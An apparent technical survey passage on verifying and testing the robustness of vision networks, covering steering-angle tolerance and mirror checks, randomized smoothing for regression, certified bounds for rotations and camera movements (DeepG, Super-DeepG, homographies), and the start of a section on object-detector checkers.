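| Rotation | 7,819 (7%) | 1,207 (14%) | 1,722 (21%) | 373 (4%) |
| Shear | 5,561 (2%) | 51 (1%) | 258 (5%) | 505 (10%) |
| Scale | 4,286 (2%) | 304 (3%) | 783 (8%) | 8 (0.1%) |
| Translation | 24 (6%) | 109 (27%) | 43 (11%) | 123 (31%) |

The brightness and contrast results are the most worrying, because lighting should have little effect on where a car steers. The occlusion results don't allow a fair comparison between Rambo and the Dave models. They make Rambo look much steadier, but the numbers of mask positions imply a mask 21 pixels square in every case, which covers 4.4 per cent of a Dave image and only 0.9 per cent of a Rambo image.

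When Pei and colleagues raised t for Dave-orig, the number of violations fell fairly evenly, without the sharp first drop that raising k to 2 produced for a classifier. That drop probably occurred because many label changes only swap a classifier's top two labels, and setting k to 2 permits all of those at once. Changes of angle vary continuously, so each increase in t permits only the changes just above the old limit.

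The number of violations depends on the range of rotations as well as the tolerance. Widening the range from 2 to 3 degrees in either direction raised Dave-orig's average from 1,361 violations to 3,573, although the wider range contains only about 50% more angles.

Some of the translation violations may be correct steering. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), which describes Dave-2, explains that Nvidia's training data included views shifted sideways, as if the car had drifted from the centre of its lane. The engineers relabelled each shifted view with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. A model that has learned this should change its steering angle when the picture shifts sideways, and a large enough correction violates tolerance safety.

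### A tolerance based on the model's errors

*DeepTest* had earlier used a rule that takes its tolerance from the model's accuracy. If θ is the human driver's angle for the original photograph and θ′ is the model's angle for the altered one, the rule is:

(θ − θ′)² ≤ λ × MSE.

MSE is the model's mean squared error on unaltered photographs, and λ is a multiplier that the tester chooses. The rule compares the output with a human's answer, so it can catch a model that is consistently wrong. But it also allows larger errors from less accurate models. *DeepTest* lists errors of 0.06 for a model called Chauffeur and 0.10 for one called Epoch. With λ = 5, Chauffeur would pass if it missed the human's angle by up to 14 degrees, and Epoch by up to 18, when the largest possible angle is 25.

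The number of reported violations depended heavily on λ, which sets the tolerance, even though the models' outputs were the same each time. For simple changes such as blurring and brightness, three models produced 23,391 violations at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. For artificial fog, the counts were 9,018, 4,448 and 2,801.

The counts for simple changes also depend on a filter. A rotation of 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle, so *DeepTest* dropped any transformation that raised a model's average error by more than a small amount. The filter removes unfair tests, but it can also remove a fair test that the model fails on most photographs. After filtering, the researchers inspected the violations at λ = 5 by hand and judged 130 of 6,339 to be false alarms.

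Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, went back to comparing the model's own outputs with each other, within a fixed error bound. They also objected to the images in *DeepTest*, where rain was little more than lines drawn over a photograph. They trained a network on YouTube footage of snow and heavy rain, used it to add that weather to sunny driving scenes, and found thousands of inconsistent steering angles in Udacity models.

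### When the output should change

Pei and colleagues left reflection out of the steering tests because they considered mirrored images unrealistic for self-driving cars. Tolerance safety would also have been the wrong checker for mirrored images, because mirroring turns a left-hand bend into a right-hand bend, so the steering angle should change sign.

Zhang and colleagues give a general form that covers this case: f(T(x)) = U(f(x)), where U is the change that the output should undergo. Their illustration is the sine function, for which sin(−x) = −sin(x). For a mirrored road, U reverses the sign, and with a tolerance the checker becomes:

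|f(T(x)) + f(x)| ≤ t.

A model that returns 0.30 for a bend and −0.27 for its mirror image passes at t = 0.05, because the two outputs sum to 0.03. Under tolerance safety, the same pair would count as a change of 0.57.

The mirror rule can also expose a fault that tolerance safety misses. Suppose a model always steers 0.04 too far to the right. When the light changes, both outputs contain this error, so it cancels when the checker subtracts one from the other. Under the mirror rule, the two errors add up to 0.08.

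Developers already use the same idea in training. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) describes flipping about half the frames from a car's centre camera and reversing their steering angles, so that the training data contains as many left turns as right turns. The side cameras' frames were not flipped, because that would have swapped the left and right viewpoints and made the steering corrections wrong.

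Mirroring an image of an American road reverses its bends, but it also puts the car on the left and reverses the lettering on signs. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) trained a network on mirrored American footage and tested it on Australian highways, where traffic keeps left. Its steering angles swung between −60 and 80 degrees, and its mean squared error of 930 was the worst of the four models they compared. They attribute this to mirrored signs and other features that flipping reverses. After further training on Australian footage, the same model had the lowest error, 3.5. A violation of the mirror rule may therefore show only that a model was never trained on traffic that keeps to the other side of the road.

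Mirroring a photograph reverses any lettering in it, such as the word "Slow" painted on a road. One way to avoid this is to mirror a map that marks each region of the scene by type, since the map doesn't include the lettering. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) does this to test models that predict where people will walk.

Other rules give only the direction of the change. *AutoMT* (2025) uses a language model to turn traffic laws into tests, such as adding a red light at an intersection and requiring the car to slow down. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires a lower speed when a pedestrian appears in front of the car or when the weather changes from sunny to rainy. The checker depends on the output as well as the transformation. For example, Zhang and colleagues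 also test cars in rain, but they check the steering angle and require it to stay nearly the same. A rule that speed must fall also needs a minimum reduction, because otherwise a car that slows by 0.01 mph will pass, and an exception for a car that has already stopped.

### Relative and absolute checkers

Tolerance safety and the mirror rule are relative checkers, which compare two outputs of the same model. Like the same-label check, tolerance safety passes a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that steers left at a right-hand bend in every kind of light. An absolute checker tests the output against a fixed limit, so it would catch this mistake, but someone must know which limit applies to which inputs.

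In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried to prove an absolute property of a network developed by Audi. The network, a backup for the main system, uses images of the road to choose the next point for the car to drive to. The property is that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

The limit on the output is a simple inequality, but nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a formula over pixels. Cheng and colleagues therefore had people label images by whether the road bent right, and trained a small classifier to predict those labels from the activity of neurons near the network's output. They then used a solver to search for neuron values that would make the classifier detect a right bend while the network steered far left. If no such values exist, the property holds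 wherever the classifier is right.

This approach also made the proof manageable, because the solver had to analyse only the last few layers. Cheng and colleagues limited the search to the ranges of neuron values seen in training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, to exclude values that no real road would produce. The proof is valid only inside those ranges, so the car needs a monitor that warns when a value falls outside them.

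Under these conditions, they could prove that the network never steers far left at a right-hand bend, but not that it never steers straight ahead there. They suspect that the network itself is at fault. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the classifier did little better than chance. The last layers had apparently discarded that information because the network didn't need it to choose a path.

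The proof doesn't cover images of right-hand bends that the classifier misses, so Cheng and colleagues reduce the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the chance of such a miss. The classifier takes as input the same neurons that determine the steering, so if the earlier layers mistake a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, the classifier and the steering are both likely to be wrong. The proof is therefore most likely to leave out the images on which the network is most dangerous.

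### Certifying an averaged model

VeriVis establishes tolerance safety by trying every image, which is impossible when each pixel can change independently. Randomized smoothing can deal with such perturbations, but it does so by replacing the model. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, apply the method to models with numerical outputs. They replace f with its average output over noisy copies of the input:

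g(x) = E[f(x + e)],

where e adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. The user chooses a tolerance t, and the method calculates a radius R such that:

|g(x + c) − g(x)| ≤ t for every c of size at most R.

The size of an image change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The certificate guarantees tolerance safety for the averaged model g, but the output of f may still change sharply when the image changes slightly.

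Averaging helps because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. Their averages can differ by a lot only if f varies a lot under the noise. In the simplest version of the method, that variation is all one needs to know. If C is the variance of f's outputs over the noisy copies, then:

R = σ √(ln(1 + t²/C)).

For example, when σ = 0.5 and the tolerance is 10 degrees, R is 0.42 if the outputs have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and 0.24 if their standard deviation is 20 degrees.

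Zhang and Frank get a larger radius by also using G, the steepness of g at x. The output can then shift, for a perturbation of size r, by at most:

√(C − σ²G²) × √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²) + rG.

The last term is the shift the slope alone would produce, and the rest allows for any shift the slope doesn't account for. R is the largest r for which the total stays within t. A third version, which gives the best results, also uses the known limits of the output, such as −180 to 180 degrees.

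This version was tested on two tasks with 100 images each. In the first, a network estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. The angle is the network's output, and the input transformation is still a change to the pixel values. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, the average radius was 0.210, against 0.120 for the best earlier method. On images of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 0.210 could change every pixel by about 2 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

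In the second task, a network estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. With a tolerance of six years, the average certified radius was 2.152, compared with 0.817 for the earlier method, which certified no radius for 59 of the 100 faces. Spread evenly over the whole image, a change of 2.152 shifts every colour value by about 5 brightness levels.

These certificates would be proofs if C and G were known exactly. Zhang and Frank estimate C and G from thousands of noisy copies, so each certificate holds only at a stated confidence, 90 per cent in these comparisons. That confidence is itself approximate and becomes exact only as the number of copies grows without limit. When they attacked 100 of the digit images, they found a violation inside the certified radius for two, which was within the error rate they had expected.

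### From one frame to a path

A car can leave its lane even if the steering error on every frame is within a set limit, because a small error that persists will eventually carry the car off the road. A large error may hardly matter if it reverses at the next frame. Each error also changes the camera images that follow, so the model soon receives images that were not in the test set.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, work backwards from the width of the lane to a steering tolerance. Their simulated lane is 3.5 metres wide and their car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. A constant steering error δ, in radians, turns a car with speed v and wheelbase L at a rate of vδ/L. The error in its heading therefore grows in proportion to time, and its sideways distance in proportion to time squared. After τ seconds, the car is off course by:

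v²τ²δ / (2L).

At 20 miles per hour, a steering error δ of 0.84 degrees lasting 1.85 seconds would move a car with a wheelbase of 3.005 metres sideways by the full 0.668 metres it has to spare. Doubling the speed would cut the tolerable error to a quarter. If VeriVis's 0.1 does mean 2.5 degrees, an error of that size would move the car two metres sideways in the same time at the original speed. But at that speed, a 5-degree error lasting one 0.2-second frame, followed by an equal error in the opposite direction, would move it only 9 centimetres.

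Ghalan and colleagues first tested the error on the worst single frame against their tolerance, but this rejected models that drove without trouble, so they switched to the average error along the whole route. For each of two simulated roads, they trained one small network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. At each point on the route, a verifier bounded the change in steering for every blend of a clear image and a foggy, dark or low-sun image. A model passed if no combination of blends along the route could push the average error beyond the tolerance.

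The verdicts agreed with simulated drives in 10 of 12 cases, leaving out the clear conditions, where the result is true by definition. All six cases on the highway agreed, but Ghalan and colleagues had set the 1.85 seconds by observing when cars left the lane on that same road. Four of the six cases on the second road, a city arterial, agreed. In the other two, the model drove safely but failed the check, which allows fog or darkness to vary from point to point in ways the test drives did not.

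The averaging also has a weakness, since an error to the left in one bend can cancel an error to the right in another. On the arterial, the model trained only in clear conditions left its lane on every foggy lap, although its average error in full fog was 69 per cent of the tolerance. The check failed this model only because the average slightly exceeded the tolerance at a blend of 41 per cent fog. That fault can't explain the failed laps, which took place in full fog, although Ghalan and colleagues attribute them to it.

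Closed-loop verification checks the car's path directly, so it needs no steering tolerance. The checker becomes a condition on the car's position, such as staying within 0.668 metres of the lane's centre at every step. To prove that this condition holds, a verifier starts with a range of possible states, bounds the images the camera could produce from them, bounds the controller's responses to those images, and calculates a range that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the process from that new range.

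Bounding the images is the hard part. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) does this by splitting the scene into objects. In Acrobot, a standard simulated task with two linked arms, the first arm rotates about a fixed point, and the second both rotates and moves with the end of the first. If the first arm's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees, its picture is rotated by an angle in that range. The method bounds each object's pixel values separately, then combines the results into bounds on the whole image.

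Estornell and colleagues tested controllers for a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Acrobot. The ranges they obtained were useful several steps into the future but grew looser with every step. For Acrobot, they loosened fastest with the largest images. With images 100 pixels square, bounding a single observation took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The method requires known equations of motion and a scene that can be divided into distinct objects, so it suits simulations better than real roads.

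In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use a neural network to generate the camera images instead. Their main test is an emergency braking system that must stop a car before it hits an obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and followed each for up to 11.9 seconds, with 20 braking decisions a second. Using an existing generator of grey images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 3,868 undecided.

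Most of those failures are probably unavoidable. The paper's braking figures imply that even full braking would be too late for starting positions equivalent to about 3,150 cells. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 57 metres to stop.

The grey images took 1,043 hours of computing on a graphics processor. Akinwande and colleagues generated colour images with a network of their own and had decided 82 per cent of the cells for these images after 550 hours. All these results apply to 32-by-32-pixel images from a generator, and no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera.

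## Rotations and camera movement: proof by bounding pixel values

Geometry determines which part of the original photograph each pixel of a rotated picture comes from, so rotation requires no image generator. VeriVis used this geometry to list every distinct rotated image, but interpolation makes the list far longer, or infinite if the interpolated values are not rounded. The alternative is to calculate limits on each pixel's value over a range of angles, then prove that the model gives the right label to every image within those limits.

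*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a tool that bounds pixel values with sloping lines. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt it for graphics processors as Super-DeepG. The 2026 team works at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and wants to verify networks that find runways during landing. In both tools, the transformation T(x; c) rotates x by an angle c, and the parameter space C is an interval, such as −30 to 30 degrees.

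### Following one pixel

To find the value of a pixel in the rotated image, DeepG works backwards. It takes the pixel's position (i, j), measured from the centre, and undoes the rotation to find the source point in the original image:

(i cos c + j sin c, −i sin c + j cos c).

This point usually falls between pixels, so DeepG uses bilinear interpolation, which gives the closest of the four surrounding pixels the most weight.

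Balunović and colleagues follow one pixel of a handwritten digit from MNIST, using coordinates in which neighbouring pixels are two units apart. When the digit turns by 45 degrees, the pixel at (5, 1) takes its value from the point (2.83, 4.24) in the original image. That value is a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. The nearest, at (3, 5), has a weight of 57 per cent, the one at (3, 3) has 35 per cent, and the other two share the remaining 8 per cent. The result is about 0.30, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

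As the angle changes, the source point moves along a circle and the pixel's value follows a curve, which may have a kink wherever the point moves into a new group of four pixels. DeepG replaces the curve with two straight lines, one never above it and one never below it.

To find the lower line, DeepG samples angles and calculates the pixel's value at each. It then finds the line that is closest to the sampled values on average without going above any of them. In the example, the angle φ runs from 0 to 0.785 radians (45 degrees), and the line is 1.07 − 0.9φ.

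| Angle φ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Line | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0 |

The line is correct at the five samples but not everywhere. At φ = 0 it gives 1.07, but no pixel can be brighter than 1, so DeepG has to lower the line until it is below the curve at every angle.

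### Correcting the line

The correction relies on a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change. This limit exists because the source point moves at a limited speed and brightness changes gradually between neighbouring pixels.

Suppose, for illustration, that the gap can change by at most 1.2 per radian. The angle 0 is 0.1 radians from the nearest sample, where the gap is 0, so the gap at 0 is at least −0.12. The largest angle, 0.785, is 0.085 from the last sample, so the gap there is at least −0.10. Between the samples at 0.5 and 0.7, the gap starts at 0.17 and ends at 0, so it can't fall below −0.04. It can't fall below −0.12 between the other samples either. Lowering the line by 0.12, to 0.95 − 0.9φ, therefore makes it valid at every angle, even though we calculated the pixel's value at only five.

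This correction may be larger than necessary, and checking more angles shrinks it. DeepG repeatedly splits the part of the range where the line could be most wrong, until the largest error is known to within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.02, it found an error of 0.08 and lowered the line by their sum, to 0.97 − 0.9φ. It finds the upper line in the same way.

DeepG is slow because it calls a general-purpose solver for every pixel and then searches for the largest error one step at a time. Cohen and colleagues replaced both steps with direct formulas. They proved that the best line always touches at least one sample, so Super-DeepG calculates the best line through each sample and keeps the best of those. For the correction, it divides the range into N equal parts and calculates the gap at the middle of each. If L is the Lipschitz constant, the gap is nowhere smaller than:

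(smallest gap at a midpoint) − L × (width of the range) / 2N.

Neither calculation has to wait for the result of a search, so a graphics processor can handle all the pixels at once.

The published formula for the slope through each sample has its two cases reversed. For the first sample in the table, it requires the slopes to earlier samples, which don't exist. Swapping the cases gives the correct slope, −0.9. If the program had the same error, its bounds would be looser than necessary but still valid, because the correction step can turn any line into a valid bound.

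### From pixel values to a margin between scores

Together, the lines define an over-approximation of the set of rotated images. At any angle, each pixel may take any value between its two lines, independently of the other pixels, so the approximation includes many images that no rotation could produce.

The lines bound the exact interpolated values. If the software rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels, the value can change by up to 0.002, and the proof covers the rounded image only if the bounds include a margin of that size.

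A verifier then carries the lines through the network. Much of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, and a weighted sum of straight lines is another straight line. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.3 + 0.1c and 0.2 + 0.1c as c goes from 0 to 4 degrees, and a neuron subtracts the second from the first. Using the lines, the verifier computes a result of 0.1 at every angle. Using only the constant ranges 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.6, it would have to allow any result from −0.3 to 0.5. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, Balunović and colleagues certified 87.8 per cent of the correctly classified images with lines, but only 7.1 per cent with constant ranges.

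Many neurons also replace negative values with zero. When a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, its output no longer follows a straight line, so the verifier has to enclose it between two new lines. Each enclosure loosens the bounds, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer.

Splitting the range of angles, as in the brightness example, reduces the problem, because over one degree a pixel's value changes almost linearly with the angle and fewer neurons could be either active or inactive. Covering −30 to 30 degrees in one-degree steps takes 60 separate proofs.

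At the end, the verifier has a lower and an upper bound on the score of each class. The checker requires the true class to score highest, which is certain if, for every other class:

(lower bound on the true class's score) − (upper bound on the other class's score) > 0.

In the stop sign example, the first bounds gave a margin of 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. This result was inconclusive because the two scores might reach those extremes at different parameter values. Some verifiers avoid this problem by bounding the difference between the two scores directly.

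The property applies only to images that the model labels correctly before rotation, so here the checker gives the same result whether it uses the true label or the model's earlier answer.

### What Super-DeepG proved

Cohen and colleagues tested both tools on 100 images from each collection. The photographs in TinyImageNet are somewhat larger than those in CIFAR-10 and fall into 200 classes instead of ten.

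| Images | Rotation | Width of pieces | Correct before rotation | Certified | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 48.38 | 1.14 |
| MNIST | ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | 0.02° | 59% | 18% | not run | 3.73 |

Super-DeepG certified every MNIST image that the network classified correctly when it used one-degree pieces. It also ran faster than with six-degree pieces, because narrow pieces need far fewer samples and midpoints to get good bounds.

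The speed-ups of 526 times on MNIST and 315 times on CIFAR-10 come partly from the hardware. Super-DeepG ran on a graphics processor, while DeepG, which can't use one for this work, ran on an older 20-core processor. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepG took 78 seconds per image on a different machine, for the same CIFAR-10 task and with the same certified rate of 65 per cent. Compared with that, Super-DeepG is about 10 times as fast, or 41 times with its quickest settings, which took 1.90 seconds. The two groups may have configured DeepG differently, so the gain from the new formulas is uncertain.

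The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were trained on rotated images and on images with adversarial noise. The TinyImageNet network had no special training for rotation, so its 18 per cent is a better guide to what the method can prove about networks without such training.

### Cruder and tighter bounds

Yang and colleagues built a verifier called FGV that bounds each pixel with a constant range. These bounds are sound but loose, so FGV tightens them by splitting the range of angles into a very large number of pieces. The team also trained networks so that loose bounds would be enough. On MNIST, FGV certified 94.2 per cent of 10,000 images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, taking less than a thousandth of a second per image. It did much worse without that training. On the CIFAR-10 network for which Super-DeepG certified 65 per cent of images, Cohen and colleagues could not get FGV above 23 per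 cent, even with ten million pieces.

FGV also works for steering models, which have no rival scores to compare, so the verifier computes a range for the output. Yang and colleagues rotated Udacity driving photographs by up to two degrees. For a network with ordinary training, the certified range was 180 degrees wide, which ruled out nothing. For one trained with FGV, the average width was 5.43 degrees. The range also includes the output for the unrotated photograph, so a photograph whose range is 5.43 degrees wide is tolerance safe for t = 5.43 degrees.

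Randomized smoothing scales to larger networks, but it can wrongly certify an unsafe range, and evaluating the averaged model may take up to 10,000 runs of the network for each image.

Batten and colleagues instead made the bounds tighter. Their method, PWL, puts two connected line segments below each pixel's curve and two above it, so the bounds can follow a bend. They passed these bounds to VENUS, a complete verifier. For a small convolutional network and rotations of up to 10 degrees, the certified rate rose from 20 per cent with single lines to 48 per cent with PWL. When they repeated one of DeepG's CIFAR-10 tests, though, most of the improvement came from VENUS. The certified share was 54.2 per cent with DeepG, 65.0 per cent with single lines and VENUS, and 66.0 per cent with PWL and VENUS.

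### Unsafe, undecided or out of time

An image without a certificate may be unsafe, or the verifier may have failed to prove it safe. To help distinguish these cases, Balunović and colleagues also tried 100 random transformations of each image and counted the images for which at least one changed the label. The table gives percentages of the correctly classified images. The last column is 100 minus the other two.

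| Images and transformation | Certified | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 87.8% | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| MNIST, rotation ±5° with scaling, contrast and brightness | 34.0% | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 87.8% | 10.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° with shear | 54.2% | 5.6% | 40.2% |

For rotation alone, DeepG certified the same share of images in both collections, but it failed to certify the rest for different reasons. On MNIST, it certified 86 of 98 images, and the random search found no violations among the other 12. Those 12 were safe, since all 98 images were later certified using one-degree pieces. On CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 65 of 74 images, and the random search found violations on 8 of the other 9, so no verifier, however precise, could certify more than 66.

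Even a counterexample from a complete verifier may not be real, because the verifier checks the over-approximation, which can include images that no rotation produces. In Batten and colleagues' results for a two-layer MNIST network and a small shear, VENUS reached a verdict on all 50 images with both kinds of bounds. It proved 20 per cent safe with single lines and 26 per cent safe with PWL, and found counterexamples for the rest. So for at least three images, the counterexample found with the looser single-line bounds was not a sheared version of the digit. Running the model on the original image, transformed by the angle or shear in question, shows whether a violation is real.

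For a six-layer network and rotations of up to 15 degrees, PWL and VENUS certified 2 per cent of images and reported counterexamples for 32 per cent. The other 66 per cent timed out after 30 minutes. Reporting only the 2 per cent certified rate would make the network look far worse than the evidence warrants.

### Making the camera's position the parameter

Rotating a picture in its own plane reproduces only one camera movement, roll about the line of sight. Turning left or right (yaw), tilting up or down (pitch) and moving through space all change the perspective. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended PWL to these movements in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, using the camera's change of position or orientation as the parameter c.

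The extension relies on a fact about flat surfaces. Any two photographs of the same flat surface are related by a homography, a transformation that keeps straight lines straight and that a 3 by 3 matrix can describe:

H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹.

K contains the camera's focal length and the centre of its image, R is the change in the camera's orientation, and t is the change in its position. The vector n gives the direction the surface faces, and d is the surface's distance from the camera. The verifier can use H to calculate the source point of every pixel without a three-dimensional model of the scene.

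For yaw, the formula for the source point's horizontal position u₀ simplifies to:

u₀ = x_c + f tan(ψ + α).

Here x_c is the centre of the image, f is the focal length in pixels and ψ is the yaw. α is the angle between the camera's line of sight and the direction of the pixel, so tan α = (u − x_c)/f for a pixel at horizontal position u. If f is 100 pixels, a yaw of 5 degrees moves the source point of the central pixel by 8.7 pixels, that of a pixel 20 to the right of the centre by 9.3, and that of a pixel 40 to the right by 10.5. The movement grows by unequal amounts over equal distances, which no combination of rotation, scaling, shear and shifting can reproduce.

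The verifier fits lines to samples and corrects them as before, but finding the Lipschitz constant takes more care. No Lipschitz constant exists near ψ + α = 90 degrees, because the tangent grows without limit there. Durand and colleagues calculated this critical yaw for each pixel and found values between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside the ranges they wanted to verify. Within those ranges, the source point moves horizontally at a speed of f / cos²(ψ + α) pixels per radian. This speed is easy to bound because it is greatest at one end of the range. The verifier multiplies this maximum speed by the steepest change in brightness along the point's path, does the same for the vertical movement, and adds the slope of the fitted line.

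In a list of corrections, Durand and colleagues report that the PWL code had left out that last term. The term is needed because the gap between the curve and the line changes at a rate that depends on both. If leaving it out makes the constant too small, the correction is also too small, and a line that crosses the curve could pass as a valid bound. This error could therefore invalidate a proof, unlike the one in Super-DeepG's slope formula.

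### Certified rates for camera movement

Durand and colleagues tested their method on networks from the annual verification competition, using 100 images from each collection. For an MNIST network, the certified rate fell quickly as the range of yaw widened.

| Yaw from 0 to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

Wide ranges make the pixel curves harder to enclose, so the rate of zero at 10 degrees doesn't mean that every digit becomes unrecognisable to the network. Durand and colleagues point out that the usual remedy is to split the range, but they apparently didn't do that here.

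The next table compares the six movements. Each rotation ranges from 0 to 5 degrees and each change of position from 0 to 1 metre. The traffic signs come from GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German road signs.

| Movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forwards | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 73% | 83% | 0% |
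| Vertical | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll is the same transformation that DeepG and Super-DeepG handle, but the MNIST rate here is 61 per cent for 5 degrees, compared with Super-DeepG's 98 per cent for 30 degrees in either direction. The competition network has a different design, and Super-DeepG's network had trained on rotated digits. Super-DeepG also proved the property one degree at a time. A certified rate therefore depends on the network, the bounds and how the range of angles is split, so rates from different papers are weak evidence of which verifier is better.

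The verifier did not certify the traffic sign network for any movement, but 178 of the attempts timed out (out of 600, if all 100 signs went through all six movements). In the rest, it presumably found counterexamples within the over-approximation. These may not be real views of a sign, but many probably are, because other researchers had already found networks of this kind fragile under simple pixel noise.

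The number of timeouts also differs between two CIFAR-10 networks with similar certified rates for yaw. One network has a certified rate of 7 per cent with one timeout, while a wider network has 6 per cent with 50 timeouts. The 50 images that timed out are half of those tested on the wider network and could still turn out to be safe.

### How the camera model enters the specification

The formula for T is part of the property, so every assumption behind it limits what a proof covers.

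When a camera turns without moving, the homography reduces to K R K⁻¹ and is correct for any scene. The rates for roll, pitch and yaw therefore don't depend on the assumption that the scene is flat. The rates for changes of position do, and their formulas place the flat surface on the ground beneath a level camera. This suits runways and road markings, but not upright signs. If a camera moves sideways in front of an upright sign, the image of the sign shifts, whereas these formulas slant it. The rate of 73 per cent for sideways movement on MNIST is, in effect, for digits lying flat on the ground. The method also assumes that nothing comes between the camera and the surface as the view changes.

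Durand and colleagues assume that the lens's distortion is known and that software has already removed it. If the correction is slightly wrong, pixels end up in places that the property doesn't cover. They also had to choose a focal length, because MNIST digits did not come from a camera with a known lens, and they picked one that gave the angles reasonable effects. Halving the focal length would roughly halve how far a small yaw moves the digit, so "25 per cent at 5 degrees" means little until someone measures the focal length of the camera in question.

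When a camera turns, part of the new view lies outside the original photograph, so the software has to fill it in. Benchmarks usually use black padding. This matches the background on MNIST, but on a photograph it adds a dark edge that no real turn would produce. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, the certified rate was 34 per cent with black padding and 42 per cent with repeated edge pixels or a mirrored border. At 5 degrees, every kind of padding gave between 7 and 9 per cent. Mirrored padding made no difference to the results for traffic signs.

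### A runway classifier

Durand and colleagues also trained their own network to tell pilots whether a runway is visible, which could help them decide whether to continue an approach. It classified 594 of 656 test images correctly, or 91 per cent. To keep verification feasible, they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and left out those in which the runway was present but very small. They certified 16 per cent of the correctly classified images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree.

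The first figure is surprisingly low for such a small movement. If the camera is level and 100 metres above the ground, then by the paper's formula, moving it 10 centimetres sideways shifts the picture by at most 0.016 pixels, which can change a pixel's value by at most 0.016. The correction step in the competition tests had a tolerance of 0.01, so each bound could be up to 0.01 looser than necessary. If the runway test used the same tolerance, the slack in the bounds may have been as large as the effect of the movement. The low rate could then be due more to the network's sensitivity to faint noise in every pixel than to its sensitivity to the camera's position.

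The rate for rotation is also hard to interpret, because the network had trained on pictures rotated by up to 10 degrees. Such training can make violations rare without making proofs easy. When Balunović and colleagues trained an MNIST network on shifted digits, random shifts of up to two pixels produced violations on only 4 per cent of images, but DeepG could certify just 46.5 per cent. Adding adversarial noise to the training raised the certified rate to 77 per cent, but reduced the share of images with a known violation only from 4 to 1 per cent. Durand and colleagues describe the runway results as evidence of practical vulnerability, but establishing that would require showing that a camera movement within the range changes the classifier's answer.

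## Object detectors: when the output is a set of boxes

The runway classifier that Durand and colleagues trained reports only whether a runway is visible. Landing also requires the runway's location, which an object detector can provide. A detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it finds. Each box has four coordinates, a class label such as "runway" or "car", and a confidence score from 0 to 1.

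The network inside a detector outputs a fixed number of boxes for every image, often hundreds or thousands, and the detector discards those with low confidence. Several of the remaining boxes may surround the same object, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the one with the highest confidence and deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it heavily. The number of boxes left varies from image to image.

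Neither earlier checker suits a set of boxes. Requiring identical output is too strict for box coordinates, as it was for steering angles. Tolerance safety subtracts one output from another, but there is no obvious way to subtract a list of three boxes from a list of two. Even when each list holds a single box, an error of ten pixels matters more for a distant car than for one that fills the picture.

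### Intersection over union

The usual measure of how well two boxes agree is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(a, b) = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside at least one of them).

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when two boxes coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. A checker can require the IoU between the detector's box and the true box to be at least a threshold t, often 0.5.

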